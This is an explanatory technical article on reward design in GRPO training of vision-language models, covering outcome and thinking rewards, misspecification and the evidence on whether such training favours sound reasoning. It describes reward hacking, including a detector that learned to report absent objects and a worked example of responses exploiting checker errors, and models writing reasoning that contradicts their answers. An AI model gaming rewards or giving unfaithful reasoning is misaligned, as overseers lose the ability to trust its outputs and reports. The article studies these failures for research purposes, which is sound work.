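# Flawed rewards and reasoning quality in the reinforcement learning of vision-language models

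## How vision-language models are trained with rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images or video as well as text and answers in text. After the main training on images and captions, many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model answers questions about images, a program scores the responses, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In most of these runs, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The score usually depends only on the answer, so accuracy can rise without better reasoning. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy gains on visual questions often came with reasoning that contradicted the answer or misdescribed the image.

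### Origins and current use

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a text-only model that solved mathematics problems. The established method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same question. In January 2025 the company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied GRPO to a much larger text-only model and replaced the learned reward model of the earlier work with simple rules. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Vision researchers adopted the method within weeks. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*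 (2025) compares its work with three other multimodal replications, all on small models from the Qwen2-VL family. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to image classification and object detection. It reported a gain of 24.3 percentage points in fine-grained classification from about 100 training examples, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning lost 4.3 points. In April 2025 Shen, Liu and colleagues released a general framework for such training in *VLM-R1* (2025).

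By 2026, GRPO was a default. *CRAFT* (2026), which concerns models for mobile networks, calls it the "de facto" choice for reasoning training, and *S1-VL* (2026) calls it widely adopted while using a variant with a smoother clipping rule. These are impressions, not counts. Still, *LoopVL* (2026) follows nearly the same recipe as the 2025 papers, and *Visual-RFT++* (2026) extends reward-driven fine-tuning to models that call tools. Named variants such as DAPO and GSPO, both described in *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), change the clipping and the weighting of tokens but keep the comparison within a group.

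### One training step

Suppose the training data contain a bar chart of a shop's bicycle sales: 30 in January, 45 in February, 40 in March and 60 in April. The question is how many more bicycles the shop sold in its best month than in its worst. The stored answer is 30.

The policy, which is the model being trained, receives the chart and the question. It generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so repeated runs on the same question give different responses. The number of responses drawn per question depends on the available compute. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64, *DeepSeek-R1* 16, and Shen and colleagues 8, while *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) drew 4 in its vision-language runs. Here are eight invented responses to the bicycle question, with a reward of 1 for a final answer of 30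 and 0 for anything else.

| Written reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 60, January 30; 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +0.77 |
| Reads all four bars correctly, picks the highest and lowest, subtracts | 30 | 1 | +0.77 |
| April 70, January 40; 70 − 40 = 30 | 30 | 1 | +0.77 |
| April 60; a worst month is usually half the best, so the gap is 30 | 30 | 1 | +0.77 |
| April 60, March 40; sales grew by 20 | 30 | 1 | +0.77 |
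| Takes March, at 40, for the worst month; 60 − 40 = 20 | 20 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Takes February, at 45, for the worst month; 60 − 45 = 15 | 15 | 0 | −1.29 |
| April 60, January 30; 60 − 30 = 20 | 20 | 0 | −1.29 |

The last column is the advantage, which measures how far a response's reward lies above or below the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

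Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Five of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. A correct response gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or +0.77, and a wrong one gets −1.29. Had only one response been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success gets a much harder push than a common one. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the question would teach the model nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator so that this case does not divide by zero.)

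The optimiser then changes the weights to increase the GRPO objective. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, it is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

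Here $q$ is the prompt, which consists of the chart and the question, and $o_i$ is the $i$-th response. $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$ is the probability that the current policy assigns to that response. $\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}$ is the snapshot of the policy that generated the eight responses, so the ratio $\rho_i$ starts at 1 and moves as the weights change. A ratio of 1.1 means that the response has become 10% more likely since the model generated it. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over training questions and the groups sampled for them.

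Raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip limits how much the objective can gain this way from a single batch. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the term for a correct bicycle response stops growing once the response is 20% more likely than before, and the term for a wrong one stops improving once its probability has fallen by 20%. If an update instead makes a wrong response 50% more likely, the minimum selects the unclipped value, −1.94, so the gradient still acts to lower the response's probability. The clip has no effect in a run that makes a single update per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did, because the ratio is still exactly 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient. It can take effect when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, split each set of 8,192 responses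 into 16 parts and updated on each in turn.

The remaining term is the KL penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the policy's starting point, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the copy's. GRPO estimates it from the sampled text as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

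which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. A token that the policy has made twice as likely as the reference model does costs 0.19, and a token it has made ten times as likely costs 1.40. The coefficient $\beta$ scales that cost, and practice varies widely: 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps), and no penalty at all in the vision-language runs of *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*. Shen and colleagues used 0.04 for one task and zero for another. The usual reason for keeping the penalty is the one in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026), that without it a model might improve at the trained format and lose its general ability to understand images or write coherently. The penalty takes no account of whether a departure from the reference model is an improvement.

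*DeepSeekMath* writes the same objective token by token, with a ratio for each token and an average over the length of each response. But every token in a response receives the same advantage. In the bicycle group, training therefore reinforces the false reading "April 70" as much as the true reading "April 60", because both appear in responses that ended in 30. It also makes two correct readings in the last row of the table less likely, because a subtraction error followed them.

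### What the rewards measure

An outcome reward is computed from the final answer alone, without considering the reasoning. For a number or a multiple-choice letter, it is normally 1 if the answer matches the stored one and 0 otherwise. Other answer types need rules that give partial credit. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, scored transcribed text by its word error rate and free-form answers by the overlap of their wording with a reference text. For questions whose answer is a region of the image, Liu and colleagues used intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. These rules take little compute, and they are reliable as long as the stored answer is right and the rule recognises correct answers in unexpected forms. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*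 (2026) uses an outcome reward, end-to-end accuracy, as its only reward.

Most recipes add a format reward, which checks that the response encloses its reasoning in one pair of tags and its answer in another. *DeepSeek-R1* added the format and outcome rewards with equal weight, and Kancheti and colleagues gave each a weight of one half. The format reward does not depend on the text between the tags, although *CRAFT* also requires that the reasoning not be empty or degenerate. The influence of the format reward tends to fade because, once every response in a group has the right tags, they all receive the same bonus. GRPO cancels this bonus when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so only the outcome reward still distinguishes the responses.

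An external reward model is a separate model that scores responses during training. It can be trained for the purpose or be a general model with a grading prompt. Some external reward models score the reasoning itself, and this score is called a thinking reward. Fan and colleagues, for example, trained a small VLM to give the reasoning a score between 0 and 1, regardless of whether the final answer was correct. A reward model that isn't given the image cannot check visual claims against it, and any reward model makes mistakes that a string match does not. *DeepSeek-R1* did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them is expensive. It did use them for general requests, where no rule could check the answer.

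### Right answers and sound reasoning

Reasoning is sound when its claims about the image are true, its steps are valid, and the answer follows from them. The first two responses in the bicycle group meet all three conditions. The other three responses with correct answers each break a different condition. One misreads both bars by ten, and the errors cancel. Another reads April correctly but then relies on a made-up rule that bad months sell half as much as good ones, which happens to hold in this chart. The remaining one makes true statements about March and April that lead to 20, then answers 30.

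Kancheti and colleagues divide reasoning quality into two properties that VLM researchers can measure. Grounding means that the visual claims match the image, and consistency means that the reasoning leads to the stated answer. Neither implies the other. In one of their examples, a model's reasoning led to "lamp", but it answered "box", which was correct. A response can have both properties and still be unsound, because a step in the middle of its reasoning can be wrong.

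An outcome reward gives all five correct responses the same reward. Fan and colleagues criticize GRPO with such rewards for encouraging correct answers equally, whether the thinking behind them is sound or flawed. Flawed reasoning matters even to a user who only wants the answer, because cancelling errors and lucky rules of thumb do not carry over to the next chart. It also gives a false account to a reader who relies on the written reasoning to check the answer.

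### Misspecification and reward hacking

A reward is misspecified when it fails to rank responses as the designers would. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat the reward used in training as a proxy for a true objective that nobody can compute directly, and define misspecification as any failure of the proxy to preserve the true objective's ordering. The bicycle reward is misspecified because it gives the honest reading and the double misreading the same score, although the designers would prefer the honest one. With a strict string match, it could also reverse the designers' ranking, because a careful response that ended in "thirty" would score 0, below the response with the made-up rule.

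Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires optimisation to shift probability towards responses that score well on the proxy but do worse on the true objective. A reward can therefore be misspecified before training starts, but a policy trained on it may or may not learn to hack it. A reward that does not distinguish sound from unsound reasoning may still favour sound reasoning if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

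Shen and colleagues found a flawed reward in object detection. They asked a model to find a list of objects in an image, some of them absent, and rewarded it with mean average precision, the standard detection score. The scoring software ignored any category that did not appear in the image's annotations, so boxes for absent objects did not lower the reward, and the model learned to report every object it was asked to find. When tested on all 80 categories of COCO, a common detection dataset, it scored 11.8, down from 14.2 before training. The researchers then multiplied the reward by the ratio of true boxes to predicted boxes, capped at 1, and the model trained with this reward scored 21.1.

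### Why images make checking harder

In a text-only word problem, every fact that the answer depends on is in the text, so a judge that reads the problem and the response can find a false premise. In a chart question, the decisive facts are in the image. Comparing the model's answer of "30" with the reference answer of "30" doesn't show whether the model read any bars. A judge that reads only the text does little better, because the arithmetic in "April 70, January 40, so 30" is correct even if the bars show other values. The consistency judge of Kancheti and colleagues is designed to check only whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, so it can pass reasoning that misdescribes the image.

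They cover the gap with another judge, a VLM that receives the image and marks each visual claim as correct or incorrect. This is an improvement, but it makes the reward depend on how accurately a second model reads the image, and the judge may well misread the same bar in a chart that the policy misreads. Rewards are more reliable for questions whose answer is a location, since a model can seldom guess a bounding box without using the image. Even then, a well-placed box is evidence about the answer but provides little evidence about the reasoning that precedes it.

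A model can also make a true claim about an image without using the image. If most sales charts in the training data rise from left to right, a model can name April as the best month from the question and that pattern alone, and a judge that has the image will mark the claim correct. Researchers call it a visual shortcut when a model answers from language patterns or other cues without using the relevant visual content. Detecting a shortcut requires changing or removing the image and checking whether the answer changes, so a reward computed from a single response to a single image cannot detect one.

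## When group-relative training favours sound reasoning

In the bicycle group, training reinforced three unsound responses as strongly as the two sound ones, but on average it still favoured sound reasoning. Both sound responses had an advantage of +0.77, whereas the six unsound ones, half of which ended in the right answer, averaged −0.26. The sound responses did better because they reached the right answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about GRPO and tests it on text-only models that solve mathematics problems.

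### The theorem

For a given question, let $p$ be the share of sampled responses with sound reasoning, $s$ the mean reward of the sound responses and $u$ the mean reward of the unsound ones. With a reward of 1 or 0, $s$ and $u$ are simply the probabilities that each kind of response matches the stored answer. The mean reward over all responses is

$$\mu = ps + (1-p)u$$

The distance of each kind from that mean is

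$$s-\mu=(1-p)(s-u), \qquad u-\mu=-p(s-u)$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards, so the expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-p)(s-u)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{unsound}]=\frac{-p(s-u)}{\sigma}$$

Because $p$, $1-p$ and $\sigma$ are all positive, the signs of the expected advantages depend only on $s-u$. If sound responses earn more on average, their expected advantage is positive and that of unsound responses is negative. The bicycle group fits the formula. It has $p=0.25$, $s=1$ and $u=0.5$, so the sound advantage is 0.75 × 0.5 / 0.484, or +0.77.

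Wen and colleagues assume that $s$ is greater than $u$. They call this assumption logical coherence and argue that pre-training on huge amounts of text makes it plausible. They also assume that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values, and that its rewards are not all equal. Their version of the update leaves out the clip and the KL penalty.

For rewards of 1 and 0, the sign does not depend on a large group. Let $a$ be the average advantage of a response that earned 1, and $b$ that of a response that earned 0. The expected advantage of a sound response is $sa+(1-s)b$. The average over all responses, $\mu a+(1-\mu)b$, is zero, because the advantages in any group sum to zero. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives $(s-\mu)(a-b)$, and since $a$ is larger than $b$, this has the sign of $s-u$ even with two responses per group.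 Small groups mainly waste data, because more of them contain only right answers or only wrong ones.

The same algebra applies to an external reward model if $s$ and $u$ are the mean scores it gives to sound and unsound responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The reward model may misjudge many individual responses and still favour sound reasoning, provided its average score is higher for sound responses. When a recipe adds several rewards, their gaps add too. Suppose an outcome reward has a gap of −0.05, and a thinking reward with a weight of one half gives sound responses 0.7 and unsound ones 0.5 on average. The thinking reward contributes +0.10, so the total gap is +0.05.

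Graded scores bring back the need for large groups. With two responses per group, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are. For example, a judge might give sound responses 1.0 in 40% of cases and 0.4 in the rest, a mean of 0.64, and give every unsound response 0.5. Sound responses score higher on average, but the unsound response scores higher in 60% of pairs that contain one of each, so training favours unsound responses. Larger groups weaken this effect because the advantage then depends more on the size of the differences between scores.

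### How close the two rewards can get

The size of the advantage depends heavily on $u$. These cases all use a reward of 1 or 0, with $p=0.3$ and $s=0.9$. For such a reward, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$.

| $u$ | Mean reward | $\sigma$ | Sound advantage | Unsound advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.865 | 0.34 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.935 | 0.25 | −0.14 | +0.06 |

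When $u$ is 0.85, the condition $s>u$ still holds, but the push towards sound reasoning is about a seventh of what it was at 0.40, and 31% of groups of eight responses contain only correct answers and so have no effect. When $u$ is 0.95, GRPO trains the model away from sound reasoning, even though 90% of sound responses earn the reward.

That reversal requires a faulty checker. A sound response ends in the right answer by definition, so $s$ can only fall below 1 if the stored answer is wrong or the matching rule rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form. With a flawless checker, $s$ is 1 and $u$ cannot exceed it, so the reward may fail to separate sound from unsound reasoning but cannot favour the unsound kind. Wrong stored answers do more harm if they follow a pattern than if they are random. If the annotators of a chart dataset often read the wrong bar, a model that makes the same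 mistake will match their answers more often than a model that reads the chart correctly.

In visual tasks, language priors raise $u$. A language prior is a tendency to give the usual answer to a question, whatever the image shows. Its effect depends on the form of the question. If unsound responses were pure guesses, $u$ might be 0.05 for a free-form number, and the sound advantage in the setting above would be +1.29. It would be +0.92 for a multiple-choice question with four options and +0.58 for a yes-or-no question. If the answer to yes-or-no questions is "yes" 80% of the time and the model has learned to answer "yes", the sound advantage falls to +0.19.

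These figures are averages over questions, whereas $u$ in the theorem belongs to a single question. In the earlier example, a model guesses that the last month on a sales chart was the best. On a rising chart, the usual kind, $u$ is close to 1 and the reward hardly distinguishes guessing from reading the bars. The advantage of reading them is large on a falling chart, where $u$ is close to 0. Nearly all of the pressure against guessing therefore comes from the few questions on which the guess fails, and there is almost no pressure if the dataset lacks such questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from pre-training can lead a model to right answers through spurious correlations, and that GRPO may then reinforce those biases.

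### Why the share of sound reasoning may rise and then fall

Wen and colleagues conclude from the signs of the two advantages that $p$ increases monotonically. They expect $s$ to rise and $u$ to fall during training, which would widen the gap. But $u$ averages over very different kinds of unsound response, and training changes their proportions.

The following example is derived from the formulas, not from an experiment. Suppose the responses to a question are of three types:

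- sound responses, with a share of 0.3 and a mean reward of 0.9;
- careless responses, with a share of 0.6 and a mean reward of 0.3;
- exploiting responses, which reproduce a systematic error in the checker, with a share of 0.1 and a mean reward of 1.0.

The mean reward for unsound responses is (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.0) / 0.7 = 0.4. The condition $s>u$ easily holds, and the expected advantages are the same as in the first case in the table, +0.70 for sound responses and −0.30 for unsound ones. But within the unsound group, the careless responses have an expected advantage of −0.50 and the exploiting ones +0.90.

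How training changes the probabilities depends on the update rule. One common idealisation multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its advantage times a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this kind for individual tokens. When the rule is applied to the three types, the exploiting type grows fastest from the first step. In the table, progress is the step size divided by $\sigma$, added up over the steps so far.

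| Progress | Sound | Careless | Exploiting | $u$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 5.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The sound share doubles and then collapses, while the mean reward rises throughout, so someone who stopped the run at 5.1 would report a success. The turning point comes exactly when $u$ reaches $s$. The theorem gives the right sign at every moment, but a condition that holds at the start of training may not hold later. Sound reasoning gains share early on because careless responses are losing it. Once those are gone, only the exploiting type remains alongside sound reasoning, and it earns a higher reward, so the sound share falls.

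Under a plain gradient update, the order of events is different. If each type has its own logit (the number that a softmax turns into a probability), the logit grows in proportion to the type's current probability multiplied by its advantage. Leaving out the common factor $1/\sigma$, this product is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 for the sound type and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for the exploiting type. The sound type therefore pulls ahead at first. The exploiting type starts to catch up only after the careless responses have nearly disappeared, but it eventually overtakes the sound type. A real network follows neither rule exactly, because its responses share weights, so an update to one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

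The outcome is less severe with a flawless checker. Suppose the sound type also earns 1.0, and the remaining unsound type is a shortcut that always happens to give the right answer. The careless responses disappear as before, but the other two types now earn the same reward. Under the exponential rule they keep their original ratio of three to one, so $p$ stops at 0.75. Accuracy is then perfect, although a quarter of the responses are unsound.

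There is some evidence that real training selects in this way. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) sorted a text-only model's responses to mathematics problems by reasoning pattern and compared them with those of a variant trained with verifiable rewards. The trained model used the patterns with the highest success rates more often and the less successful ones less often. Both the theorem and the three-type example predict this shift, since both depend on success rates and not on whether a pattern is sound.

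### Which reward errors do harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked how much a wrong reward matters given how often the model produces the response being rewarded. They analysed a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite list of outputs and exact gradients, and compared training on the true reward with training on a flawed proxy. They found that some errors in the proxy were harmless or even useful.

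Their central result concerns mediocre outputs, which earn more than the average but less than the best. Because a plain gradient update multiplies each output's advantage by its probability, a common mediocre output can grow faster than a rare excellent one and displace it. In a visual example, again derived rather than measured, sound reasoning has a probability of 5% and a reward of 0.9, a habitual shortcut has 80% and 0.8, and failures have 15% and no reward. The mean reward for unsound outputs is 0.67, well below $s$, so sound reasoning has a positive advantage, as the theorem states. But its logit grows at only 0.011, compared with 0.092 for the shortcut, and after the softmax its probability falls from the first step. Under this rule, a positive expected advantage therefore does not guarantee that $p$ rises even briefly.

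Shang and colleagues proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. In their simulations, the best output earned 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and everything else −1. The policy concentrated its probability on the mediocre output and stalled. When they gave that output −1 too, an error relative to the true reward, the policy moved straight to the best one. In the shortcut example, cutting the shortcut's reward from 0.8 to zero likewise makes the share of sound reasoning grow at once.

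By the same reasoning, two kinds of reward error are harmful. A high reward for a bad output can lead to reward hacking. A middling reward for a bad but common output can stall training, even if it is too low to make that output the optimum. An error that leaves an output below the current average reward usually does little damage, because the output loses probability anyway. But if the output is one of the best, the error suppresses what training should find. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found a similar asymmetry in agents that learn from a VLM's scores, where rewarding behaviour that had not achieved the goal lowered the final training score more than failing to reward behaviour that had.

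Errors on very rare outputs are also nearly harmless in this analysis, but only for a limited time. The proof requires the initial probability of the misjudged outputs to be below a bound that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The exploiting type in the earlier example started at 10%, and with a lower starting share it would still have come to dominate, but later.

Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small text-only model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts that each carried two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point per satisfied constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response satisfied both. When the untrained model satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Both rewards tended to work when the starting rates were about equal,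 but in some cases with unequal starting rates, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. A VLM reward that adds separate points for describing the image and for answering correctly has the same structure, so a model that already finds one part easy could likewise learn only that part.

Their other test shows that a reward model's effect is hard to predict. They trained four text-only models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as a stand-in for the truth. The usual quality measure is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model puts the better response first. A version that ignored errors on low-scoring responses usually predicted the outcome of training better, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

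### When every answer in the group is right

As a model gets more accurate, more of its groups contain only correct answers. In those groups the outcome reward cancels, so if the recipe includes a thinking reward, the advantages depend only on differences between the thinking scores. For example, if four correct responses have thinking scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the mean is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

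Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same advantages. Normalisation removes the scale, so a judge that scores four responses almost identically moves the model as strongly as one that scores them very differently. Lowering the thinking reward's weight does not help when all four answers are right, because the weight multiplies the deviations and the standard deviation alike. The small constant in the denominator helps only if it is comparable to the spread of the scores. If the fourth response had been wrong, and each right answer earned 1 on top of its thinking score, the three correct responses would have had advantages of +0.55, +0.58 and +0.60, so the judge's small distinctions would hardly have mattered.

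If those small distinctions are pure noise, they add variance but no consistent direction, so a slight bias is more dangerous. Suppose that on questions the model always answers correctly, the judge scores sound reasoning 0.01 lower than unsound reasoning, perhaps because it prefers a confident tone, and that the standard deviation is again 0.0112. With $p$ at 0.3, the expected advantage of sound responses is −0.63, which nearly offsets the +0.70 they get on a question where $u$ is 0.4 and the outcome reward works well. The theorem still holds for each question separately, but dividing by $\sigma$ gives the questions with the least informative scores as much influence as the rest. Fan and colleagues' Trust-GRPO addresses a related weakness by weighting a thinking reward according to how reliable it appears.

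In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score one image at a time. Images generated from the same prompt often got nearly identical scores, and normalisation turned the small gaps into large advantages, which the researchers call an illusory advantage. Scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model pushed the images towards oversaturated colours, and another towards an unnaturally dark style.

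Their remedy was to compare the images in pairs and reward each image by its win rate within the group. On their own benchmark of how well images follow prompts, the untrained model scored 61.30. Training on the better of the two single-image reward models raised this to 63.62, and training on win rates raised it to 69.46. They credit part of the gain to the larger spread of win rates, but this is doubtful because GRPO normalises rewards within each group. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as the thinking scores produced. Win rates can limit the influence of an outlier. In a group of eight, an image that scores slightly above seven identical ones gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas the top image in a strict ranking by win rate gets +1.53. Any other benefit has to come from a more reliable ordering.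 The main comparison cannot isolate that benefit, because the pairwise judge was also a different model, one that reasons before it decides.

### Counting sound solutions

To find out whether GRPO favours sound reasoning in practice, one has to measure soundness separately from accuracy. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts a response only if both its answer and its chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If $G$ sampled responses include $D$ that meet both conditions, then

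$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of $D$. In the bicycle group, five of the eight answers are right, but only two come from sound reasoning. Pass@1 is therefore 0.625 and CoT-Pass@1 is 0.25. Pass@2 is 0.89 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.46.

The measure contributed to a dispute over whether such training expands what a model can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a text-only base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it using a variant of GRPO. They drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on five benchmarks. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each sample three times, checking for missing steps and for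 calculation, logical and conceptual errors. Wen and colleagues plotted the results under three standards, which required at least one, a majority or all three of the judgements to be favourable. They also checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

The base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K as the number of samples grew, and sometimes overtook it. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every sample size on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of problems from an American mathematics competition. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorisation cannot explain the gap there. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model did not improve on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The two measures diverge because the base model can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning.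 On a problem about a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola, for example, it assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the intersection of its diagonals, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

The researchers also repeated the training and reached about 44% on AIME 2024, short of the 50% that the recipe's developers had reported. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning began to rise in the earliest steps, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within 20 steps. An outcome reward gives no direct reason for that share to rise, because it treats all correct answers to a question alike. If training affected each response separately, the bicycle group would end up with two sound responses in every five, the same ratio as among its correct answers at the start. The rising share suggests that training strengthens ways of reasoning that apply to many questions, and that the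 sound ones succeed on more of those questions.

After 180 steps, though, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, and a substantial fraction of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On the harder questions, accuracy rose faster than reasoning quality. One would expect this pattern when $u$ approaches $s$ and the reward stops separating the two.

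The results depend on the judge. Repeating a judgement three times reduces errors only if the errors are independent, and a model that misses a subtle flaw once is likely to miss it again. The trained model may also write in a style that such a judge is more likely to approve. But the gap on AIME remained under the strictest of the three standards, so it is fairly good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning in text-only mathematics. It doesn't settle whether they do so for questions about images, where a guess from the question alone is more often right.

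### Better accuracy without an informative reward

Accuracy can rise even when the reward does not separate good responses from bad ones, as Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a text-only mathematics model, with GRPO under five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain in percentage points |
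|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| An answer in the required box, right or wrong | +13.8 |

With a coin-toss reward, $s$ and $u$ are equal, and every kind of response has an expected advantage of zero under the theorem. With the wrong-answer reward, a sound response receives no reward, so the theorem would predict a decline in sound reasoning. Accuracy rose in both cases because of a factor the theorem doesn't cover.

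Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run code. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, against 35.0% for the rest (the paper's introduction gives 28.0%). Training with the coin-toss reward raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. When the researchers rewarded correct formatting only in responses without Python, the reward no longer improved this model.

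A random reward can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clip, according to the February 2026 revision of Shao and colleagues' paper. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain up to 0.1 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token with a probability of 0.02 can gain only 0.004. Random updates in both directions therefore don't cancel out, and on balance they favour what the model already tends to write. In the original experiments, runs without the clip did not reproduce the steady gain over 650 steps, and their accuracy rose or fell by chance.

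Later work disputes this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, arguing that the Qwen models' earlier training data probably included the MATH-500 problems and that further training merely helped the models recall the solutions. Shao and colleagues' own results support this view. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain.

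Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They derived limits on the bias that the clip introduces and concluded that it is too weak to teach the model anything useful. In their analysis, the clip makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also found that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models, which would be hard to explain by a leak into the Qwen mathematics models. Shao and colleagues had found that such rewards nearly always failed outside the Qwen family, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that for a Llama model they worked on only two types of task. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues doubt that the effect is real and attribute the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation.

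The cause is therefore unsettled, and the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. The experiments do show that a large gain on one model family is weak evidence about the reward. This matters for vision-language research because many of the early studies trained small Qwen models. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with a spurious reward as a control. If a VLM's accuracy improves nearly as much with a random reward as with a carefully designed thinking reward, the design has contributed little to that improvement.

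## Training against a learned judge of reasoning

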